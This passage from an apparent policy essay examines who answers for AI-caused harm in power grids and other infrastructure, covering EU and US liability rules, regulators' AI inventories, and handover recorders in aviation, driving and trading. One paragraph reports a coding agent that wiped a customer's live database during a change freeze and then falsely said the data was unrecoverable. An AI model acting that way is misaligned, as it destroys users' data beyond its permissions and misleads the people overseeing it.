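Too much blame can also fall on someone who had too little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator, as the nearest human, absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

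One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But someone had left the valves on the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out.

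The automated system had triggered the shutdown based on a direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, but the operators had no such reading and had to infer the level from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

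Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems, including the poor design of the control room, but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

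Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions as isolated events, when designers had decided what the operators could see and managers had decided which faults to tolerate. The case shows the limits of her argument, since the official inquiry did identify the deeper causes. A few famous accidents also can't establish how often operators take blame that belongs to others.

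In the experiments for *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, participants read about an AI system that wrongly classed a hospital patient as low priority, and the patient then died. In the first experiment, 260 participants blamed the nurse who oversaw the system about equally whether she had to authorise each decision or could only step in when necessary. Their ratings of her blame changed sharply only when she had no part in the decision.

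The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the system was designed. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations the staff thought decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood its abilities and limits. In the bad version, neither was true. Bad design increased the blame on the hospital's IT staff and its board, but made no significant difference to the blame on the nurse. If people react similarly to a blackout, evidence that a tool was badly designed may increase the blame on its designers without much reducing the blame on the operator. This is only a reasonable guess, because both experiments used short stories about a hospital.

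### Whether ordinary negligence fills the gap

Several philosophers think Matthias's gap is mostly an illusion. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue in *Technologically blurred accountability?* that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Neither requires anyone to have predicted the exact harm.

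Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's live database in 2025, during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Although nobody could have predicted those particular commands, an engineer could easily have foreseen that an agent able to write to a live database might one day damage it. Replit afterwards made the separation of development and live data automatic, which it could have done before the incident.

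Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility consists of several practices, and that a gap appears only if people reduce them to one. These practices include blaming someone and demanding an explanation or a change of conduct. A grid company whose staff did nothing wrong may not deserve blame for a blackout, but it still owes its customers an explanation. It took on that duty when it agreed to run the grid, and it still has that duty after buying an AI tool.

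In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more clearly when one occurs and to explain why it would matter. Suppose a supplier tested its tool thoroughly, the company trained its staff well, the operator checked the plan, and a line failed anyway. Nobody is to blame, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no computer, and the victims can still receive compensation.

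One answer to Königs is that people keep looking for someone to blame. John Danaher argued this in 2016 about robots that cause harm, warning that people who want punishment may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. A responsibility gap would then be dangerous because it creates a moral crumple zone.

Defenders of the gap also reply to the argument from negligence that a learning machine's output is unpredictable in principle, so blaming a person for it is unjust unless someone has suitably constrained the machine. This reply is weak for infrastructure, because a company that knows it can't predict a tool still decides how much authority to give it and can limit what it does, as Google did with its cooling system. A company that connects an unpredictable tool to a breaker without any limits is careless in doing so.

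Medsker and Virmani argue that there is an "accountability vacuum", but much of their evidence supports the sceptics. They convincingly object to calling AI systems autonomous, because the word hides the people who chose the systems' objectives, their permissions and where they would run. That objection implies that there are people to hold responsible. The vacuum they describe is mainly a failure of law and procedure to reach those people.

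The sceptics therefore have the stronger moral argument in most infrastructure cases, but they don't solve the practical problem. To show negligence, an investigator has to establish what a careful person would have done and whether that would have prevented the outage. Separability requires the same comparison. If nobody can tell whether the operator would have opened line B without the tool, someone may be responsible, but investigators may be unable to identify that person or prove their fault. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, even people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist accept that it can be hard to work out who is to blame and how much.

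### When every company acts reasonably

Both sides of that debate usually have a single accident in mind. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, covers harm to whole societies and classifies the risks by who caused them and whether anyone intended the harm. Its first category is "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people and organisations build and use the AI that does the damage, and no one is uniquely accountable for it.

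A story about a "production web" illustrates the problem. Competing software companies sell tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. The tools work well, so companies give them more authority, until heavily automated firms are trading mostly with one another. No firm can afford to stop alone. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but together the firms use up resources that people need to survive.

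The story is speculative, but RAND's power grid simulation has a similar structure on a small scale. A company that adopted unrestricted AI after careful testing would have met any normal standard of care, yet the grid could still collapse if enough other companies did the same.

Negligence law is little help here because it judges each party's conduct separately. The duty belongs most naturally with a body that can see the whole system, such as a regulator or the organisation that balances the grid. That body can limit what all the companies' tools may do, but only if it knows which tools they have. Most laws that now apply to AI in infrastructure deal with one product, one company or one injured person at a time.

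### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act, as adopted, defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Under the preamble, safety components of critical infrastructure protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for the system to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

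An AI tool that warns of overloaded lines seems to fit this description, while one that only chooses the cheapest power stations probably does not. GridOptions and similar tools are harder to classify, because the same switching plan can both protect a line and save money. A supplier may also argue that its product is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only prepares material for a human assessment. That argument would be hard to sustain for a tool whose list of plans determines what the operator considers.

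The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room can be both.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the system's risks | Follow the instructions for use |
| Use suitable training data | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
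| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Test for accuracy and robustness, and supply documentation and instructions | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a risk |

Providers and deployers must also both keep logs. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that bought an office tool for analysing past faults and connected it to the alarms in its control room could therefore become a provider.

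Article 14 of the Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The experiments with doctors give little reason to think awareness is enough.

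Medsker and Virmani propose three tests for genuine oversight. People need to know why the system proposes an action and whether it can be undone, they need time to evaluate the proposal, and the system's architecture must enforce their right to refuse. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does much to meet the first and third tests, but it sets no minimum time for evaluation. A system could provide a clear explanation and a working stop button and still give the operator only four seconds to decide. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for certain uses of biometric identification, not for actions such as cutting power to part of a city.

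Providers will also have to report serious incidents, including any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. They will have two days to report such a disruption after becoming aware of it. The duty to report begins once the provider has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that can't tell whether its tool or the operator caused an outage therefore has some room to argue that it has nothing to report yet. It is also debatable whether an outage counts as irreversible if the power comes back after a few hours.

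Residents get little directly from these rules. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but this does not cover the infrastructure category. Companies that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to residents who lost power.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. An infrastructure company that installs a tool in 2026 could therefore run it for years without the Act's oversight rules applying.

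### Compensation for defective software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, is more useful to an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

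This removes much of the difficulty that Matthias described, because the victim does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the recommendation to open line B. A small part of his argument still applies to one defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. It depends on the knowledge that existed anywhere in the world, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance.

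The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most people would have no hope of doing this for a neural network, and the directive helps them in two ways.

Once claimants have presented enough facts to make their case plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so a supplier could not satisfy such an order by handing over only the model's weights.

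The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective if any one of these conditions holds:

- The defendant failed to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

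If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. If the case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulties even after disclosure, they need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The presumptions put the financial risk on the manufacturer when machine decisions are hard to tell from human ones. A manufacturer that can't reconstruct what its tool did will struggle to rebut a presumption against it, so manufacturers have a financial reason to keep good records. If a defect and a mistake by another party, such as the operator, together caused the harm, the directive still requires the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full, though it may try to recover part of the money from the other party under national law.

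The directive leaves out much of the damage a blackout causes. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of data they don't use for work. A factory that loses production or a shop that loses a day's sales has to rely on contracts and national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped such claimants by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and Medsker and Virmani consider the withdrawal part of a wider regulatory retreat.

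An infrastructure company is not usually the manufacturer of a tool it buys, but it becomes one if it substantially modifies the tool outside the original manufacturer's control. It is also the manufacturer of any tool it develops for its own use. The company may be liable for the electricity itself, which the EU's product liability directive treats as a product. In a 2022 case about a surge that damaged equipment, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older rules that a network company counts as a producer if it changes the voltage of electricity for its customers. An outage is harder to describe as a defective product, since the company delivered nothing.

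### American courts and the autonomy defence

California rules out one defence in civil cases over harm allegedly caused by AI. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada had already tried a similar argument. After Jake Moffatt relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, the company told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani note that the case was unusually simple, with one identifiable victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it.

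Under AB 316, an injured person still has to prove some ground for the claim beyond the use of AI, such as negligence or a defective product. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault. In a grid failure, the supplier could blame the infrastructure company's poor training, and the company could blame the supplier's poor testing. The law prevents both from blaming the software as if it were a third party, but a court would still have to divide the fault between them.

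A utility's customers may also struggle to recover their losses because many American utilities have terms of service, approved by state regulators, that limit their liability for interruptions. In New York, such terms protected Con Edison from claims of ordinary negligence after the 1977 blackout. A grocery chain won compensation for spoiled food and lost business only because a jury found the utility grossly negligent, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981. Four years later, the same court rejected a claim from a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase, because the landlord, rather than the tenant, was Con Edison's customer for the lighting there.

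These cases suggest that whether a human or a machine made the error may matter less to a court than how bad the error was. A utility might be grossly negligent if it let an untested model open lines by itself, but probably not if its operator accepted one bad recommendation from a well-tested tool.

### Reliability penalties for the power grid

The companies that run America's high-voltage grid must also meet mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act places the duty to comply on the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. "Operators" here means companies, not the people in their control rooms. The maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

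A law-firm overview on Mondaq (2026) raises the question of whether a company faces the same penalties for a violation caused by an AI's decision as for one caused by a human's. The wording of the statute suggests that it does. If a grid company lets a line exceed its limit for longer than the standards allow, it has violated them whether an operator, a relay or a neural network made the mistake. The software supplier is not normally subject to the standards, so the company has to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover any of the penalty.

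How the decision came about could still affect the size of the penalty. NERC's guidelines consider the company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself, how well it cooperated, and whether it had a compliance programme. They also consider whether managers were involved in an intentional violation or an attempt to conceal one. A company that had tested its tool and could explain the failure would be in a much better position than one that had not tested it and could not explain what went wrong.

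The cybersecurity standards also affect how a company can use AI, because they require strict control over changes to important systems. A Mondaq overview says this requirement may be difficult to meet if a supplier updates its model often. The overview also warns that a company's insurance may not cover losses caused by AI.

This arrangement is simple and avoids many of the problems of telling machine decisions from human ones, because somebody always answers to the regulator. But a penalty on the company reveals little about what to fix. The company can pay, blame the operator internally and leave the tool as it was.

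### Arizona and New York ask utilities what they use

State regulators oversee the local networks that deliver power, gas and water to customers, and until 2026 they had paid little attention to AI in utility operations. In Arizona, the first state to act, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry on 24 March 2026. She asked, but did not order, the state's regulated electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI, including for planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The Arizona Corporation Commission's announcement, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), mainly emphasises efficiency and benefits to customers but also mentions security. The commission held a workshop on 21 October, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

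New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with widely accepted governance frameworks. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), the utilities must file further reports twice a year, which the commission will use to decide what rules are needed.

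The order defines AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This breadth is useful because it covers tools that don't operate grid equipment. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Con Edison uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early, and that the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation. But a billing chatbot and a tool that recommends opening a line may then appear in the same long list, and the regulator will have to work out which one could cause a blackout.

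Connecticut may follow, as its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator in October to review the use of AI in utility operations (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). They want details of each system and its level of human oversight, which an investigator would need after an accident.

Utilities may find such questions hard to answer. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a complete inventory would be only a beginning. None of these proceedings makes anyone liable for an outage, but they are the closest that American utility regulation has come to the problem Critch and Russell describe. A regulator with every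 company's inventory could at least notice if they had all bought the same tool.

### One outage under each rule

Suppose line C fails in the summer of 2028. The tool that recommended opening line B came from an outside supplier, which first sold it that spring and had never tested it in hot, still weather, when a line can safely carry less current because the air cools it less. The infrastructure company noticed two bad forecasts in June and told nobody. The operator had four minutes, ran a simulation that started from the same wrong forecast, and approved the plan. The town loses power for six hours. A woman breaks her hip on a dark staircase, a family's frozen food spoils, and a factory loses a day's production.

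The table shows how each set of rules would apply if the outage happened where those rules are in force and they had not changed by then.

| Rules | Who answers | On what grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The supplier and the infrastructure company, each for its own duties | The supplier's inadequate testing; the company's failure to act on the bad forecasts | Possible fines for both |
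| EU Product Liability Directive | The supplier | The tool was defective and caused the damage | Possible compensation for the woman and the family, none for the factory |
| California civil law with AB 316 | The supplier, the company or both | Negligence or a defective product | Possible damages; neither can blame the AI's autonomy |
| US reliability standards | The company | It broke a specific standard, for example by exceeding a line's limit | Possible penalty, no compensation |
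| New York's order | The company | It left the tool out of its inventory | A matter for the regulator, no compensation |

The operator does not appear in the second column, because employers generally answer for mistakes their staff make at work and each of these rules is aimed at companies. This generally protects the operator from having to pay compensation, but not from blame. The operator's name may be the only one in the control system's log. The company could discipline the operator for approving the plan, and the local newspaper could blame the operator, as headlines did at Three Mile Island.

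The woman's claim under the Product Liability Directive would be the strongest of the compensation claims, but she could still lose. The supplier would argue that a fall on the stairs is too remote from a wrong forecast. It might also argue that the tool was as safe as anyone could expect, because its instructions told operators to check each plan. The lack of testing in hot, still weather would help her, because such weather is foreseeable. If she won, the supplier could try to recover some of the money from the infrastructure company, and the two would have to argue over what would have happened if the company had reported the bad forecasts in June.

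Small changes to the facts would produce different results. If the supplier had put the tool on the market in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply instead, which doesn't mention software and has no comparable rules on disclosing evidence. A later update or retraining that substantially changed the tool could bring it under the new directive, so the woman's lawyer would want to know when each version was installed. If the infrastructure company had built the tool itself, it would be the manufacturer under the directive and the provider under the AI Act, so it couldn't blame anyone else.

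The hardest case would be if three companies' tools reacted to the same heatwave and together overloaded line C. Each tool might have passed its tests, and each company might have supervised its tool properly. The woman would then have to show that at least one of the products was defective, though possibly none was.

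## Rules and recorders that already keep human and machine control apart

Other industries had to tell human decisions from machine ones well before grid companies began buying AI tools, because their machines already shared work with pilots, drivers and traders. These industries adopted rules that set in advance whose instruction to follow, and recorders that log when control passes between a person and a machine.

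### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided over the German town of Überlingen. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon any of them could come too close. If a collision looks imminent, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

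The Swiss air traffic company Skyguide was controlling the flights. Its main telephone line was out of order, and up to two minutes before the collision the controller was trying to reach the Friedrichshafen tower on a reserve line. He should have given the Tupolev an instruction at least 90 seconds before the crash, but AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he first did so 44 seconds before.

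The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller's screen did not show TCAS advisories, so he could not see that his instruction contradicted one.

American rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller, but International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not cover conflicts between the two (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). National regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The pilot's guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the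 controller came first.

In November 2003, ICAO gave collision-avoidance advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japanese investigators had asked for the same rule after a near-collision in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave a conflicting instruction to one of two jets carrying a total of 677 people.

Under the rule, authority changes at the moment the advisory sounds. The crew must then follow it whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew reports the advisory, and the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft away from the others its manoeuvre affects. The controller resumes that responsibility after the crew reports returning to its assigned course and height. Flight recorders and recordings of the radio traffic let investigators work out when the advisory sounded and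 whether the crew followed it.

Pilots still move the controls, but the rule removes nearly all their discretion. Under Douer and Meyer's ResQu formula, crews that always obeyed would have a human share of zero, which is the intended result here. FlightGlobal reports that the German investigators argued that the system's design allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. The two advisories work as a pair, so a crew that uses its own judgement also undermines the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

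The investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They might also have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, as the controller expected. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A precedence rule can therefore prevent accidents even if the machine's judgement is no better than the human's.

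The rule works only if crews follow it. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had begun to follow its advisory and then switched to the controller's instruction, according to the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. Investigators could still establish what had gone wrong because they had the rule and the recordings.

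After Überlingen, the German investigators also wanted advisories to appear automatically on controllers' screens and microphones to record the ambient sound in control centres, according to FlightGlobal. The microphones would help investigators work out what a controller could have heard, which a log of instructions does not record.

### Who was driving

In a car that can drive itself for part of a journey, control may pass between the driver and the car many times a day. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires each car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving. One definition in Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition* gives its purpose as making clear "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving". The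 two can differ for several seconds during a handover.

The regulation's text comes from UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The recorder logs each event on a fixed list, and for some events it must also store the reason.

| Event | Reasons the recorder must tell apart |
|---|---|
| Activation | None |
| Deactivation | The driver used the off switch, steered, or braked or accelerated while holding the wheel |
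| Takeover request | A planned or unplanned event; an unavailable, absent or unbelted driver; a system failure; the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Weakened or blocked driver input | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | None, but separate entries for its start and end |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop | None |
| Collision or severe failure | Separate entries for a collision, a vehicle failure and a failure of the lane keeping system |

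Each entry includes the date and the time to the second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use, a detail that grid records often lack. If several events share a second, the recorder must preserve their order. The driver can't activate the system unless the recorder is working, a condition that a grid company could easily copy.

The regulation also defines the handover. The car asks the driver to take over with a light and a sound or vibration, and must escalate the request within four seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It switches off if the driver overrides it while holding the wheel, or takes the wheel and appears attentive, for instance by looking at the road. If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, ordinarily at least ten seconds after the request. An investigator can therefore establish whether the car asked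 the driver to take over and how long the driver had to respond.

However, the driver and the system can sometimes control the vehicle at the same time. If the system detects that the driver's steering or braking is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or block that input. It may also delay its own deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. The recorder must note that the system reduced the driver's input, but the regulation does not require it to store by how much.

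The UN working party that oversees these rules agreed that the recorder is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. People may also use the data to settle liability, but the working party did not consider that the main purpose.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has included a similar duty since 2017. Section 63a requires cars with highly or fully automated driving to store their position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The data normally has to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

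A later part of the same act covers vehicles that have a remote human supervisor instead of a driver. Their owners must also store when the supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre and what commands the vehicle received from outside. This is much closer to the situation in a control room, because the record separates a person's approval from the vehicle's own driving, though it still doesn't show how carefully the supervisor checked before approving.

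Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties legal responsibility to the handover between vehicle and person. The "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who could drive but isn't driving, because an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, such as running a red light, and the company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed after a takeover request runs out, whichever comes first. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

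When a driver's immunity ends at an exact moment, the record must be precise enough to show whether a crash happened before or after it. Suppose a British car gives its driver ten seconds to take over and has a recorder that only just meets Regulation 157. The recorder logs a takeover request and, ten seconds later, a collision. Because it stores times in whole seconds, the actual gap could be anything from just over nine seconds to just under eleven, so the driver may or may not have still had immunity. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 36 metres each second.

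### The new UN rules and the last-second handover

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems on motorways. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The new Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Late amendments changed its data recording requirements.

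The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it could take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, later than Connected Automated Driving expected in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, which put the date within about a month of the vote.

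UN guidance on the recorders covers more than handovers. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes entries for activation, deactivation, fallback responses and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. Around a collision, the recorder would also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors. This data could show how a dangerous situation developed while the machine was driving, as well as who had control at the end. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that people should be able to see activations and deactivations on a display in the vehicle, though data protection requirements may restrict access to the exact times.

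Recorders that store only the final state can hide the fact that a machine was in control moments earlier. In 2022 America's road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so the driver was supposed to be supervising it throughout. But a record of only its status at impact would suggest that a human had been driving alone, although nobody can take over a car in under a second.

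Driving software is most likely to fail to interpret the scene just before a crash, and it may give up control for that reason. A handover at that point therefore doesn't show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame. NHTSA's rules sensibly require companies to report serious crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so the regulator can examine that whole period before deciding how the driver and the software each contributed.

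Regulation 157 makes a sudden handover less likely, because the system must normally keep driving after a takeover request. But the regulation can't prevent a driver from looking up, seeing a stationary lorry and grabbing the wheel half a second before impact. The recorder would correctly log a steering override followed by a collision, and a careless reader would conclude that the driver caused the crash. Checking the record for an earlier takeover request would help, because if there was none, the system hadn't warned the driver.

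### Naming the trader or the algorithm

Investment firms in the European Union must report their trades to a regulator by the end of the next working day. Since 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) has required these reports to identify the person or algorithm responsible. The purpose is to catch market abuse, such as trading ahead of a client's order.

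The report records two decisions separately. Field 57 identifies who or what within the firm decided to buy or sell a financial instrument. Field 59 identifies who or what decided how to execute the trade, such as which exchange to use. If a trader decides to buy a share and leaves an algorithm to place the orders, the trader's code goes in Field 57 and the algorithm's in Field 59. The firm must give each algorithm a code unique to its program or trading strategy and never reuse that code for another.

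If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm must name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. The regulation has a similar rule for several people who share an investment decision. It does not explicitly address decisions shared by a person and an algorithm, but guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2016), apply the same idea of primary responsibility to them.

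Setting the criteria in advance is the most useful part of this arrangement, because a firm that has lost money can't decide afterwards that the algorithm was responsible for the bad trades and the trader for the good ones. However, each firm chooses its own criteria. ESMA's *Guidelines on transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation* (2016) records that firms asked what "primary responsibility" meant and whether they could enter a fixed name, such as the head trader. ESMA replied that each firm knew best what suited the way it ran its business.

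Suppose an algorithm suggests buying 10,000 shares, and a trader cuts the order to 5,000. Depending on their criteria, one firm might name the algorithm in its report because it chose the share, while another might name the trader, who set the final quantity. The regulator would know from the report whom to question first, but not what the trader would have bought without the suggestion.

Advice gets even less attention. In one of ESMA's examples, a client buys an investment that a firm recommended. ESMA treats the decision as the client's, and the firm leaves field 57 empty if it did not trade on its own account. A grid company that copied this rule would record every accepted recommendation as the operator's decision, which is roughly what control systems already do.

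Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), a firm engages in algorithmic trading if an algorithm determines something about an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either.

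The briefing is not binding, and it concerns which firms must follow the rules on testing and control rather than who is named in a report. But its test of whether a tool informs or determines an action would suit a control room better than asking who pressed the button. A tool that warns of an overload informs the operator, while one that chooses which line to open, and at what minute, determines the action. GridOptions falls somewhere in between because it produces the plans and the operator picks one.

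The reporting fields are unlikely to become more detailed soon. After firms complained about the burden of reporting, ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) held off proposing changes to the current rules until ESMA had reviewed financial reporting as a whole. Meanwhile, the EU has extended the approach to crypto-asset firms. A regulation published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires them to record the person or algorithm primarily responsible for executing a trade.

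### What equipment did, to the millisecond

Power companies have their own recorders for reconstructing disturbances. A sequence-of-events recorder in a substation monitors the electrical contacts that show whether each breaker is open or closed. When a contact changes, the recorder stores the breaker's new position and the time from a satellite-synchronised clock. A separate fault recorder starts when voltage or current changes abruptly and stores the waveforms.

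Synchronisation matters because a failure can spread through many substations in seconds. After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, investigators had to put thousands of events in order, which would have been much faster if more recorders had been synchronised. American reliability standards now require recorders at selected substations to keep time to within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Engineers can therefore tell which of two breakers opened first even within a single cycle of alternating current, which lasts about 17 milliseconds in North America.

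In the example of line B, these records would distinguish some machine actions from commands. Suppose the company also records the signals from its relays, as many do. If a relay on line C sent a signal at 15:30:07.412 and the breaker opened 50 milliseconds later, the relay opened the line. If the breaker on line B opened at 14:50 with no relay signal before it, the cause was probably a command. The control system's log may then show when the command was sent and from which user account.

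The entry doesn't show whether the operator was following a tool's recommendation. It can also be misleading if a company adds AI that acts by itself, because an AI command sent through the ordinary control system looks like any other remote command. The data may be lost if companies don't save it promptly, since the American standard requires them to keep it retrievable for only ten days.

### Where a definite handover helps and where it doesn't

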